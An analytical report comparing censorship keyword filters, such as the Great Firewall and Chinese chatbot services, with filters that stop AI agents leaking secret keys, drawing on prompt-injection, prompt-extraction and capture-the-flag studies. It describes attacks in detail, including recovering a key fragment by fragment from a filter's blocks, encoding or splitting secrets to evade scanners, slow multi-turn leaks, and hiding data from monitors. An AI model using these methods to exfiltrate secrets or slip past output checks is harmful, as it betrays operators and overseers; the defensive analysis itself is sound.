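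Whether a list goes out of date depends on what it contains. Only 17% of the terms that the Great Firewall blocked in 2014 were still on its list in the 2021 study. A company's list of project names and takeover targets could go out of date in the same way, but a list of live keys can stay current because the software that issues a new key can add it to the filter immediately.

Some agents also get the feedback that a sender needs to work out what a filter blocks. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a design in which an agent can submit a draft to find out which protected records it contains. An honest agent can use this to avoid a block, but an agent following planted instructions could use it to test disguises without sending anything. The checker in this design is a separate language model, but a word list would reveal its decisions in the same way. *Eight in Ten LLMs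 Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) also reports that one model refused to repeat text that overlapped with its secret. An attacker could use such refusals to learn which guesses were partly right.

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a payments company that no longer relies on patterns alone to check prompts before they reach an outside model provider. The company combines pattern rules with a detection model that uses context, because the same number can be harmless in one sentence and sensitive in the next. Depending on the use case, the software blocks the message, masks the sensitive parts, or replaces them with realistic substitutes and restores the originals in the response.

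### A censor can afford to miss messages

Crandall and colleagues argued that the Great Firewall worked more like a panopticon than a firewall. A panopticon is a prison whose inmates behave as if they are always watched because they can never tell when they are. Users would have to evade a panopticon almost every time, they wrote, while a single evasion defeats a firewall. A filter that misses a quarter of forbidden requests at busy times can still serve the censor if people learn to avoid the subject. It can also disrupt a protest, because organising one takes many messages among many people. Crandall and colleagues thought preventing protests mattered at least as much to the Chinese government as keeping people from reading forbidden pages. They did not measure self-censorship, so the deterrent effect is their interpretation.

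Neither effect does much to protect a secret. One successful message is enough to leak a key. An alarm doesn't deter an agent that follows a planted instruction, and the person who planted it may be anonymous. An employee who misuses an agent under their own name is easier to deter. As with the Great Firewall, a filter that independently catches 75% of attempts misses at least one in five attempts 76% of the time. To keep that risk below 1%, the filter would have to catch about 99.8% of attempts.

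A censor can succeed with a much lower detection rate. *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic* (Wu, Sippe and colleagues) describes a filter that appeared in November 2021 and blocks connections whose contents look entirely random, as those of many proxies do. It blocked each such connection with a probability of only 26.3%, but after a block it usually dropped everything the user sent to the same port of that server for two or three minutes. Browsing through a proxy opens many connections, and the chance that ten in a row escape is under 5% (0.737¹⁰), so the proxy soon becomes too unreliable to use. But a thief who only needs to send a key once would get it past the same filter 74% of the time.

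These calculations assume that each attempt is independent of the others. That fits the Great Firewall, which misses some messages at random, but a word list on an agent normally treats the same text the same way each time. Sending the unaltered key again therefore doesn't help, and a disguise that works once keeps working until somebody changes the rules. More attempts help only if the sender varies the disguise, and even then the attempts aren't independent, because a filter without decoders misses every encoding.

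An attacker can also reword the planted instruction. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) found that an older model that ignored a plain instruction to leak a secret often followed a reworded one. An attacker who tried a few wordings usually succeeded.

### Disguises that only a program can read

Only one recipient has to decode a disguised key, unlike a public morph, and that recipient is usually a program that can undo several layers of encoding without a mistake. Metere notes that existing filters check for known secrets and forbidden content, but not for data hidden in harmless-looking messages.

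*MIRAGE* (2026) used 126 scenarios to test whether detectors could find data that agents had hidden with methods such as base64, acrostics and chains of synonyms. A detector given only the output had an AUC of 0.518, which means that, given a message with hidden data and one without, it would rate the former as more suspicious 51.8% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. A monitor that also used the model's internal activity scored 0.918, but an operator who rents a model from a supplier usually can't access that activity.

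*Threat modeling and circumvention of Internet censorship* (Fifield, 2017) gives a reason why private disguises may outlast public ones. Even a badly flawed method gets past most censors while only a few people use it, and it is really tested only when it becomes popular enough for the censor to respond. A code that one attacker uses against one company may never be tested in this way.

Where programs encode and decode at both ends, a censor cannot list the disguises either. Wu and colleagues found that the Great Firewall exempts traffic that looks familiar and blocks the rest. For example, it exempts a connection if the first six bytes are printable characters or if the opening matches a normal web request. The rules the researchers inferred would have blocked about 0.6% of 1.7 billion connections at a US university, probably almost all of them innocent. The firewall limits this damage by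 applying the rules only to certain data centres' addresses and only to about a quarter of connections. In January 2022, developers of proxy software began putting printable characters at the start of each connection, and this still evaded blocking more than a year later.

If an agent's operator blocked all output that doesn't look like ordinary prose, the filter would also block legitimate files and identifiers, and it would still miss coded messages written in ordinary sentences.

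### What an operator can do that a censor cannot

An operator often knows the exact string to protect, while a censor has to predict what people will write. But this advantage applies only to secrets the operator knows about, and an agent may find a forgotten password in an old file.

The operator can also decide where the agent may connect. Fifield finds from experience that detection by address is harder to defeat than detection by content. National censors cannot block addresses freely because people and businesses need so many sites. For example, China has never blocked GitHub for more than a few days, and the usual explanation is that programmers there depend on it. An agent that processes invoices, by contrast, might need only three or four services. In 30 test runs by Lan and colleagues, an allowlist of domains stopped every request to the attacker's site, though they warn that an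 attacker could route data through a permitted site.

Another advantage is that the operator can stop the agent at the first alarm. A leak then happens only if the first attempt gets through, so if the filter catches 75% of attempts, the risk is 25%, compared with 76% if the agent is allowed five attempts. The operator also has to stop any other agent that has read the same planted text, because each one gives the attacker another first attempt. This policy is practical only if false alarms are rare. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of innocent messages, an agent that sends 100 of them finishes without interruption only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 0.1%, it does so 90% of the time.

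If an alarm leads to a review instead of a shutdown, a company can accept a higher false positive rate than a national platform can. At a rate of 0.6%, an agent that sends 1,000 messages a day would trigger six false alarms, few enough for one person to check. The same rate would produce 600,000 false alarms a day on Weibo, which gets about 100 million daily posts. Fifield notes that company and university networks often differ from national ones in how much overblocking they tolerate. Tolerance can also vary within a company, and the payments company sets separate rules for each use case.

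### Keys, names and plans

The prediction that covering more rewordings raises false positives holds for only some secrets. The operator can add the reversed, hexadecimal and base64 forms of Northwick's key to the list with little risk of false positives, because these strings are very unlikely to occur anywhere else. Even a rule that covered all 1.1 trillion look-alike spellings would match a random string of 20 letters and digits at most about once in 6 × 10²³ tries. False positives become a problem for keys when the operator bans a whole class of strings, such as everything that looks like base64.

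The words in names and plans also appear in unrelated messages. Suppose Northwick secretly plans to close its office in Leeds. A rule that flags messages containing both "Leeds" and "close" would also flag one about a customer in Leeds who wants to close an account. People who know about the plan might instead write "shut", "wind down" or "the northern site", which the rule would miss. Adding these phrases to the filter would cause more false alarms, because they can also appear in innocent messages.

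*SafeGPT* (2026), which describes a filter for companies that use language models, reports a similar difference. Aggressive pattern rules gave the highest recall for secrets with a fixed structure, but the developers found that most false alarms came from internal project names or general terms for software architecture. This was one reason they let the filter warn users or mask text instead of always blocking the message.

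A test that uses only random strings can make a filter look more precise than it would be on other data. Rahman and Kim acknowledge that using a random secret that never appears in innocent text almost guarantees a false positive rate of zero. They did not test a passphrase made of ordinary words.

### The risk of listing fragments

A filter that looks for an exact match misses a key that the agent sends in pieces. In half of their attacks, Lan and colleagues told the agent to split the sensitive data into four parts and send each in a separate web request. With direct attacks, splitting the data lowered the success rate by 17 to 37 percentage points, depending on where the instruction was in the page, but each request revealed less.

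Suppose Northwick responds by blocking any four consecutive characters of its key. A million characters of random-looking text would contain one or two of these fragments by chance, so the rule would cause few false alarms in most traffic. But a sender who can see which messages are blocked could work out the key. Every key starts with "nwk_", so the sender can try "wk_" followed by each letter and digit until the filter blocks one, then repeat with the last three known characters to find the next. This takes at most 62 guesses per character, or 1,240 for the twenty random characters, compared with up to 62²⁰ guesses for the whole key at once. If the sender tests half of the remaining candidates in each message, they need at most six messages per character, or 120 in total.

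Storing the list as hashes does not prevent this attack. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) simulated it against a filter that stopped a language model from producing any listed sequence of 20 tokens, which are words or parts of words. The filter's hashed list included 1,000 private keys that the model had not been trained on. The attacker started from the standard opening line of such a key and prompted the model to repeat a possible continuation. If the model failed, the attacker inferred that the filter had blocked the continuation. The attack recovered about 90% of the keys, with an average of roughly 340,000 queries.

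An operator can make such guessing impractical by listing only long fragments that leave out the known prefix. Twelve random letters and digits have about 3 × 10²¹ possible values. But a rule that matches only twelve characters in a row misses a key that the agent sends four characters at a time.

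## Keyword filters in Chinese chatbot services

Chinese chatbot companies have to censor text that their own models write, often while a user is reading it. Researchers have measured these filters from the outside, as they did with the Great Firewall and WeChat, so the results directly test some of the predictions about agents.

### The keyword library in China's national standard

A national standard for generative AI services came into force in China on 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba's cloud division and DeepSeek helped draft it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Under the standard, each provider should keep a keyword library of "not less than 10,000" entries and update it at least once a week. The library should include at least 200 keywords for each of eight risks, such as subversion,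 separatism and pornography, and at least 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination.

These category minimums add up to 2,500 entries, so providers can choose what the other 7,500 cover. The number of entries is a poor measure of how much a list catches, since a few short strings can match many phrases, as on the Great Firewall.

The figures come from an appendix marked "for Reference", which explains how to assess a service. The main text is less specific. It requires providers to use keywords, classification models and other means to check what users type, and to suspend service to people who keep entering forbidden material. If a model runs on the user's device, the provider must also use keyword libraries or similar technology to check the generated text. CSET comments that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are in such a competitive industry.

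Providers must also train their models to avoid forbidden content. In tests, at least 90% of a model's answers must be acceptable before any other software processes them. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse, but no more than 5% of a second set of questions on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture. A provider that blocked every sensitive subject would exceed the 5% limit.

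The standard's 31 risks include disclosing trade secrets and violating privacy, but the keyword minimums cover neither. The appendix instead relies on classification models for these, and the models should cover all 31 risks.

### Testing five services

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues presented the most detailed measurements in February 2026, in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. They ran their tests from 9 to 16 March 2025, before the standard took effect, but a 2023 regulation already prohibited chatbots from generating illegal content.

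The researchers worked with three experts on Chinese censorship to write 80 questions that seemed likely to trigger a block. They wrote each one in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, making 240 versions. They tested Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen, all with web search on. Their software entered each version five times, each time in a new chat, or 1,200 runs per service.

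They also intercepted and decrypted the traffic between their own browser and each server. A block might appear on screen as a polite suggestion to change the subject, but the traffic often also contained an explicit error code. Qwen's code indicated the stage at which the filter had acted.

An input block stops the question before the service searches the web or writes anything. A search-stage block occurs just before or just after the service sends its search results, but before it sends any of the answer. An output block interrupts or hides an answer that the service has already begun to send.

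| Service | Questions blocked at least once (of 240) | Input blocks | Search blocks | Output blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | 1 | 107 | 396 |
| Kimi | 117 | 60 | 121 | 203 |
| DeepSeek | 88 | 80 | 7 | 143 |
| Qwen | 62 | 165 | 0 | 58 |
| Doubao | 14 | 55 | 0 | 7 |

The last three columns count runs. Ablove and colleagues give some of these figures only as percentages, which the table converts into counts. (The paper's text describes the 143 as DeepSeek's input blocks, but its percentages show that they were output blocks.)

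### Consistent input blocks, inconsistent output blocks

If DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question at input in any of the five runs, it blocked that question in all five. This supports the prediction that a filter catches nearly all the text on its blocklist if it holds each message until it has finished checking. The Great Firewall, which does not hold messages, was much less reliable.

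Output blocking was much less consistent. If each question is counted separately for each service, 349 questions led to at least one output block, but only 29 did so in all five runs. (The paper's figures for individual services add up to 32, which is still under 10% of the 349.) On average, these questions led to an output block in 2.3 of five runs.

The researchers' favoured explanation for this is that the question stays the same in every run, but the model writes a new answer each time, and only some answers contain forbidden material. One of their examples fits this explanation. To answer "Who is the leader of China?", DeepSeek has to name Xi Jinping, and its filter blocked the answer in at least four of five runs in every language. So the output filters don't necessarily miss listed words more often, though the counts alone can't rule out that they also miss some at random.

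The input filters appear to use keyword rules like WeChat's, because every question that a service blocked at input contained at least one keyword or combination that triggered the filter on its own. A classifier could produce some of the same results, and Citizen Lab suspected that one did at Bing. DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao each blocked the same questions at input in both Chinese scripts but a largely different set in English, so a test in one language is weak evidence about another. Four services also blocked a question about the meaning of "May 35th", a morph for the date of the Tiananmen crackdown that is now so well known that it evades filters no better than the original.

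All 80 questions were about sensitive subjects, so the study doesn't give a false positive rate for ordinary use. The researchers ran their main tests from the United States and found similar behaviour in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. Users in mainland China may get different results.

### Text that arrives before the block

Chatbot services usually stream their answers, sending every few words to the browser as soon as the chatbot writes them. An output filter that checks the answer as it is written can recognise forbidden content only once enough of the answer exists, and by then the earlier pieces have reached the user's computer. The services then removed the text from the screen. When the researchers asked Qwen who leads China, for example, their computer received the complete answer, although the screen ended up showing only a content warning.

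Blocked answers often arrived nearly complete. On average, those from DeepSeek and Qwen were almost as long as the answers that got through, though Kimi usually stopped earlier. Baidu-Chat sent the full text even when it displayed only a word or two. Search results leaked as well, because services that blocked an answer after the search stage had already sent the links. Kimi found 27 links per question on average. Some of the links the services returned led to sites that the Great Firewall blocks, such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times*. Ablove and colleagues warn that these leaks may not last, since the companies change their services often.

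Operators elsewhere face the same choice between speed and safety. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for its filter. The default mode holds back each piece of an answer until the filter has checked it, which causes some delay. The other mode sends each piece immediately and checks it in the background, so the filter can block only later pieces. This second mode does not support masking sensitive information.

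Researchers have also built monitors that judge unfinished answers. The one in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) counts harmful tokens and stops the answer when the count reaches a set limit. The one in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) instead estimates from the text so far whether the rest is likely to be harmful. It stopped more harmful answers in time than a comparable monitor that waited for the harmful part to appear. Both were built for harmful content, where a few words may do little damage. A key is short, so a monitor that tolerates several bad tokens could let most of it through.

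If a model writes 200 characters a second and a background check takes half a second, Northwick's 30-character key, which takes 0.15 seconds to write, is sent in full before the check finishes. Even an instant check can be too late if it uses the rule that verifies the checksum. That rule matches only when the last character arrives, but a thief who knows how Northwick computes the checksum can work out the last six characters from the first 24.

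An operator who knows the exact key can avoid this with very little delay. The filter holds back any text that could be the beginning of the key and releases it as soon as the next character rules that out. It never has to hold more than 29 characters. A rule that combines several keywords has no such limit, because the last keyword may appear at the end of the answer. The Chinese services would often have to hold back the whole answer to be sure of blocking a topic before any text arrives.

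Streaming matters less for an agent's tool calls. Software normally waits for the model to finish writing a call before running the tool, so a filter can check the complete call, and the only added delay is the time the check takes.

### Reworded questions

Ablove and colleagues also tried to get past the filters by rewording blocked questions. After removing duplicates across services, they had 41 questions that were blocked at input and 197 whose answers were blocked at output. For every question, they found a rewording that passed all the filters and produced a relevant answer.

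The researchers kept adjusting a question until it worked, and they could see the result of each attempt. The 100% success rate is therefore what someone can achieve by persisting and adapting. A single attempt would succeed less often, and a question asked once in plain words would still have been blocked. The result supports the prediction that people can find disguises that pass a filter if they can see its decisions and try often enough.

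### Filters outside the model and refusals inside it

A chatbot may also refuse because its developer trained it to, without any separate filter. The two kinds of refusal can look the same on screen. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a filter on the provider's servers affects only that provider's service, while a restriction trained into the model is present in every copy, including those that other developers build on. In the paper's tests, Chinese models were more likely to refuse a political request about China than the same request about another country. The tests could not separate the effects of filtering from those of training.

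Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) came closer to separating them in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*. They studied DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In February and March 2025, they asked it to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese authorities had censored. They used DeepSeek's API, the interface that lets other programs reach the model.

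Requests on 12 topics (1.9%) returned neither reasoning nor an answer. Four produced the error message "Content Exists Risk", and the other eight produced an empty reply. The error message almost certainly came from a separate filter, since a model's own refusal would arrive as ordinary text, but the empty replies are harder to interpret.

For another 72 topics (11%), the model's reasoning dealt with the topic, but its answer did not contain a single word from it. Either training or an undisclosed filter between the reasoning and the answer could cause this, and the researchers could not tell which. They found neither problem with 20 harmless topics, but that is a small comparison group. If 11% of harmless topics had the second problem, a sample of 20 would miss it about one time in ten.

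Running the model on one's own computer bypasses any filter on the company's servers. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, ran DeepSeek-R1 this way and found that on some Chinese political subjects it still skipped its usual reasoning and either refused or gave a standard answer that praised China. At least part of the censorship must therefore be in the model.

Trained behaviour is less predictable than an input filter. Ablove and colleagues recorded 57 refusals by the models themselves, compared with about 1,400 blocks by the filters. A question that led to a model refusal did so in only about three of five runs. When they asked Qwen why the former foreign minister Qin Gang had been dismissed, one answer described a routine personnel change, while the other four cited the official account and reports of an affair.

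As that example shows, a model can also censor a subject without refusing to discuss it. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) gave several models 32 sensitive questions in Chinese. Human reviewers classified 94% of Qwen's answers and 78% of DeepSeek-R1's as propaganda. Counting only refusals or blocks would have missed these answers.

The clearest evidence of a separate filter comes from *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026), which tested how well models read company reports. Moonshot's own API refused 20 questions sent to the model Kimi K2.6. Spörer then sent the same questions through another company's service, which passed them on to Moonshot, and the model answered all of them. The model was the same in both cases, so the refusals depended on how the request reached it.

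All 20 questions were about finance. Eight concerned the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping, and two concerned Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions the Hong Kong protests. Six were about Nintendo, and Spörer found nothing politically sensitive in its report. Three DeepSeek models each refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai.

Such refusals were rare. Spörer counted 18 in 23,736 attempts with Chinese models (0.08%), excluding the 20 that disappeared with the other route. All 18 came from four models, whose combined rate was 0.15%. Three other models had no refusals, but he reached them only through outside services, and filters on their makers' own services might have blocked some questions.

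Even a low rate can be a problem for an agent because it reads so much text that its user did not write. If an agent processes 1,000 such questions a day, a rate of 0.15% means one or two unexplained failures daily. An outsider who knew a listed phrase could also stop the agent from processing a document by putting the phrase in it. To measure the failure rate, an operator has to test the model through the same service that the agent will use.

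### From forbidden topics to secret keys

The 100% success rate for reworded questions does not estimate how often a key would get past a filter. A vague or reworded answer can satisfy a user who wants to read about a forbidden topic, but a thief needs every character of a key. Some rewordings that get political content past a filter would make a key useless, though a reversible encoding would not.

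Hiding an answer after it has arrived is also more useful to a censor than to an agent's operator. Few people inspect the traffic their browser receives, so most users never see the hidden text. An attacker who steals data from an agent may use a program that reads the traffic directly.

The consistency of the input filters is the more relevant result for accidental leaks, because it suggests that a filter would catch a listed key whenever the key reached it in its usual form. The operator still has to make sure that the key reaches the filter. The services blocked answers but let the search links through, and DeepSeek-R1's reasoning contained material that its answers left out. An agent has the same gaps if the filter checks only its answers and outsiders can also see its search results or reasoning.

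The false alarms in Spörer's test are a warning mainly for operators who list ordinary words. If a secret project's name is an ordinary word, for example, listing it could make the filter stop an agent whenever an unrelated document uses that word.

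## Tests of filters that guard a secret held by a language model

Researchers who test a political filter have to judge which answers count as forbidden. They can avoid this judgment by giving a language model a known string, telling it to keep the string private, and letting people or programs try to extract it. An attack succeeds if the attacker obtains the string. These tests suit a denylist unusually well because the filter's author knows exactly which text to block.

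### The 2024 SaTML competition

Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024) organised a contest at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, and describe it in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*. Teams built defences and then attacked one another's. The organisers put each secret, a string of six random letters and digits, in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama-2 70B, both far weaker than current ones.

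The team wrote its own instructions for the system prompt and could add two filters. The Python filter was a short program that received the secret, the conversation and the model's reply, and returned the text to show the user. The LLM filter used a language model to check or edit the reply. Each of the three parts could be at most 512 characters long, which left little room for decoders.

A defence could prevent every leak by refusing every request, so the organisers rejected any that made the model much less useful. They tested each defence on questions from two standard benchmarks and held trial conversations with it. They accepted 44 of the 72 defences that teams submitted.

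Teams could practise attacking every defence for as long as they liked, with random secrets. In the scored part, the secret stayed the same, teams lost points for each additional chat, and each team had ten guesses per defence. The teams held 137,063 chats, of which 5,461 (4%) extracted a secret. Of the 65 teams that attacked, 35 broke at least one defence, and every defence was broken at least once.

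The three winning teams, Hestia, RSLLM and WreckTheLine, all planted decoys, false secrets that the model might reveal instead of the real one. WreckTheLine used five. Hestia labelled one decoy the "first secret" because it expected attackers to ask for whichever secret came first. Decoys can mislead an attacker who can't check an answer, but those of WreckTheLine and many other teams stayed the same in every chat. Attackers collected these decoys and told the model to ignore them.

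The winners' Python filters looked for the secret in several forms. Hestia's filter recognised it even if the capitalisation changed or one character was missing. RSLLM's also checked whether the secret was spelled out letter by letter, and WreckTheLine's checked for base64, base32 and hexadecimal encodings. When WreckTheLine's filter found the secret or a decoy, it replaced the model's reply with the user's own message.

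Hestia's filter also converted every reply to capitals and then had the LLM filter restore normal capitalisation. A language model can do that for ordinary sentences, but it can't recover the original capitalisation of a random string. A typical secret contained five letters, which have 2⁵ = 32 possible capitalisations, so an attacker who saw only the all-capitals version would find the right one within ten guesses 31% of the time. RSLLM used a similar method. This approach would suit few agents, because code, file names and web addresses often depend on capitals.

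Successful attackers had the model restate the secret in forms the filters did not match, some of which also preserved its capital letters. Many attackers led up to the request over several messages. The attacker sent more than one message in 32% of successful chats and 17.5% of unsuccessful ones.

Some defences helped the attackers because they responded differently when a reply contained the real secret. A team could test a possible secret this way without using one of its ten guesses. This supports the prediction that senders learn from a filter whose decisions they can see.

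A later review of the competition, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), sorts the successful attacks into four classes. For three of them, it recommends converting text to a standard form before filtering. This doesn't help against the fourth, in which the attacker persuades the model that the request is part of legitimate work. But if the model then writes the secret in plain form, a filter on the output can still catch it.

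### Why every defence fell when 96% of chats failed

An attacker needs only one successful chat to break a defence, and each defence faced about 3,100 chats on average. If each chat independently had a 4% chance of success, attackers would have a 50% chance of breaking a defence after 17 chats (1 − 0.96¹⁷ ≈ 50%) and a 99% chance after 113.

The real chats were not independent. Attacking teams were paired with defences 1,186 times, with an average of 116 chats per pairing, and extracted the secret in 610 pairings (51%). Those 610 had about nine successful chats each, probably because a method that works once on a defence usually works again. Failures were related too, since the 137,063 chats began with only 40,878 different first messages, many of them variations on a common template. The 4% figure therefore partly reflects how teams used their attempts. A team could have raised it by repeating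 an attack that worked, even though the defences were no weaker.

About 27 teams attacked each defence. Even if each team had only a one in ten chance of ever breaking it, all 27 would fail about 6% of the time (0.9²⁷).

The figure that matters to an operator depends on who can attack. Anyone can try to get a secret out of a public chatbot, so its operator needs to know whether the defence can stop the best attacker. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page may get only one chance with a particular agent, but one who can buy the same filter can practise on it first, as the teams did.

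Defenders in the contest could not change a filter once the attacks began, which made their job harder in one respect than it would be in real life. An operator who reads the logs might notice thousands of failed attempts and respond.

### Filters that block copied text

Other researchers have tested filters that protect longer passages. Language models memorise parts of their training text and sometimes reproduce them, including personal details. *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes MemFree, a filter meant to stop word-for-word copying. Before the model outputs a token, the filter checks whether it would complete a run of ten tokens from the training text. If it would, the model has to pick another.

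The filter stores these runs in a Bloom filter, a compact table that matches every stored run but occasionally matches one that isn't stored. The table for 800 gigabytes of training text took up only 1.6 gigabytes because the researchers left out rare runs, which models are less likely to memorise.

The researchers tested the filter by giving four sizes of the model GPT-Neo the first 50 tokens of passages from its training text and comparing the next 50 tokens it generated with the original. The filter made the continuations less similar to the original at every model size, but some were still close copies, although nobody was attacking the filter. One change in every ten tokens is enough to satisfy the rule, so when the filter blocked a token, the model sometimes produced a near equivalent, such as a misspelling or "&" for "and", and then continued with the memorised text.

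The researchers also checked output from unfiltered models and found up to twice as many memorised passages with a looser similarity test as with a search for exact copies. A filter that blocks only exact copies could therefore miss up to half of the memorised passages. The researchers chose the looser test's threshold by inspecting examples, and they warn that it may count too many passages or too few.

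GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, had an optional commercial filter of this kind, which blocked suggestions that matched public code over roughly 150 characters. Ippolito and colleagues found that the filter failed when they wrote the beginning of a famous function in a slightly different style, because the model continued in that style and its output no longer matched. Even without such prompting, Copilot produced near-copies with small changes in capitals or spacing.

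One wrong character makes a key invalid, so a near-copy of a key is less useful than a near-copy of a paragraph. But a thief could repair a Northwick key that has only one wrong character. If the error is among the twenty random characters, there are 20 × 61 = 1,220 possible corrections, and the thief could almost certainly use the checksum to identify the right one.

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, tested a filter meant to guard system prompts, which some companies treat as trade secrets. They used 11 models and 853 prompts from three collections. For most models, the attack made 105 requests to repeat the conversation or the model's instructions, and software picked the most credible result. The researchers counted a prompt as extracted if that result contained at least 90% of the prompt's tokens. Without a filter, the attack extracted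 68% to 95% of prompts, depending on the model.

They then added a filter that returned an empty reply if the output shared any five consecutive words with the system prompt. They report results for three models, including GPT-4, and the same requests extracted nothing from any of them. Next, they tested three models of different sizes with requests for the prompt altered in a way that could be reversed.

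| Model | No filter, original requests | Filter, adapted requests |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 67.9% | 0.1% |
| Vicuna-33B | 93.5% | 35.2% |
| Llama-2 70B | 95.2% | 72.3% |

The table gives averages over the three collections. The filter did best with the smallest model, which was bad at following instructions for disguising the secret. The models differ in more than size, so the table alone can't show that size was the cause. However, the Hestia team saw something similar at SaTML, where six of the seven best defences used Llama-2. GPT-3.5 was harder to persuade, but once it cooperated, it could follow more complicated instructions for restating the secret. Newer models have even fewer such limits. Rahman and Kim asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to encode a secret in six ways, and it made no mistakes in five of them.

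A sender can leak the content of a document by paraphrasing it, without using a reversible disguise. *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors* (2024) tested a filter on a system that answers medical questions from retrieved documents. The filter blocked close copies of those documents and reduced verbatim extraction from 97.0% to 0%. Extraction by paraphrase fell only from 65.4% to 43.0%.

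### Disguises the filter's author did not anticipate

If a filter's author adds decoders for known disguises of the secret and then tests the filter on those same disguises, it will score very well, but the score will indicate little about how well it catches other disguises. Researchers therefore hold some disguises back until the filter is finished.

Rahman and Kim tested filters on an agent that read a web page containing planted instructions to send out a secret, either in plain form or in one of five disguises. Without a filter, the secret got out in 56.7% of trials. A filter that searched for the exact string blocked every plain copy but none of the disguised ones, so the rate fell only to 50.0%. When they added normalisation for all five disguises, the rate fell to 0%.

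The next test used three encodings for which the improved filter had no decoder, and the secret leaked in 33.3% of trials. One encoding leaked it every time, while the other two never did, even without a filter. A different choice of three encodings could have given any result from 0% to 100%, so the figure doesn't estimate how often an unknown encoding would succeed. The result does support the prediction that a filter misses encodings it can't decode, if the agent can produce them.

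Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, compared text scanners with other ways of detecting credential leaks. Their main alternative was a probe, a small classifier that checks a model's internal activity just before it starts to write for signs that it is about to use a credential. The probe therefore doesn't depend on the form the credential takes in the output. They also tested honeytokens, which are fake credentials planted among the real ones that reveal a leak if they appear in the output.

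The single-message tests used attacks from four public collections, and 1,000 harmless prompts to measure false positives. The study also used a separate set of ten disguises, written for the study and kept out of the probe's training data. The text scanners did worse on several of these disguises, while the probe's performance hardly changed.

To test for slow leaks, they wrote 50 conversations of 20 turns each. In each conversation, four to eight turns were attempts to extract a small part of a credential. The table shows the results for single messages, measured on Alibaba's model Qwen-7B, and for these conversations.

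| Detector | AUC, single messages | False positive rate, single messages | Conversations detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string | 0.73 | 8% | 0% |
| Approximate string | 0.80 | 11% | not reported |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.90 | 9% | not reported |
| Llama Guard (Meta's safety classifier) | 0.85 | 18% | 12% |
| Probe of internal activity | 0.998 | 1.5% | not reported |
| Honeytokens | not reported | 0% (separate test) | 6% |
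| Running total of leakage | not reported | not reported | 90% |

The exact-string scanner had the lowest AUC, a measure on which 0.5 is chance level. Its false positive rate of 8% is surprisingly high for a search for exact credentials. The scanner may also have matched fragments, or some harmless answers may have legitimately contained a credential. In the separate test on single messages, a honeytoken scanner raised no false alarms but caught only 30% of the attacks.

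The exact-string scanner missed all 50 slow leaks because no single reply contained enough of the credential to match. The running total did much better because it adds up the estimated bits revealed by each reply in the conversation. In this test, it triggered when the total reached ten bits, on average at the ninth turn. One reply can add at most log₂ 17 ≈ 4.09 bits, so the total needs at least three replies to reach ten. The five conversations it missed had most of their attacks early and ended before the total reached the limit.

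These results are preliminary, as Chauhan and Revankar acknowledge. With only 50 conversations, a detection rate of 90% is compatible with a true rate from about 79% to 96%, and the researchers wrote all the conversations themselves. The probe needs access to the model's internals, and the location of the credentials was known in advance in the experiments. The study also left out credentials in tool arguments, which the paper calls a "severe structural blind spot" because many agents use credentials mainly there.

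### Attackers who learn from each reply

People write the attacks in a fixed test set before seeing the filter, but a real attacker can look at what the filter blocked and change the next attempt. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, using only the original requests would have shown perfect protection, yet adapted requests extracted most of the prompts from the largest model.

Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, studied adaptive attackers using Gandalf, an online game in which players try to get a password out of a chatbot. They work for Lakera, which runs the game and sells protection for AI systems. In October and November 2024, about 15,000 players sent 279,675 prompts. One level used a string filter that blocked any reply containing the password. In the general version of the game, the filter also blocked player messages containing "password" or "secret". A second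 level had a language model check the conversation, a third relied on a longer system prompt, and the final level combined all three defences.

The study scores whole sessions instead of single prompts. A player who fails forty times and then gets the password counts as one successful attacker, whereas scoring each prompt would give a 2.4% success rate. In the general version, 24.4% of players beat all three single defences, but only 2.9% of those who went on to the combined level beat it. Players risk nothing and may stop when they get bored, so an attacker with more at stake might do better.

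The combination worked because the defences caught different attacks. When the researchers sent the last prompt of each session to each of the three single defences, only 14.5% of the attacks triggered all three. Among the attacks that none of them caught, the researchers could have stopped 75% by ending the session after the combined defence had flagged three messages, because it would have flagged the attackers' earlier, clumsier attempts. An attacker who had practised elsewhere would not trigger those earlier flags.

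Pfister and colleagues also measured how the string filter affected ordinary users. On 1,000 general prompts, adding it to a short defensive instruction raised the false positive rate from 0–3.2% to 2.4–8.7%, depending on the model. On 60 harmless prompts that they wrote to look suspicious, such as questions about ciphers, the rate with the filter was 24–28%.

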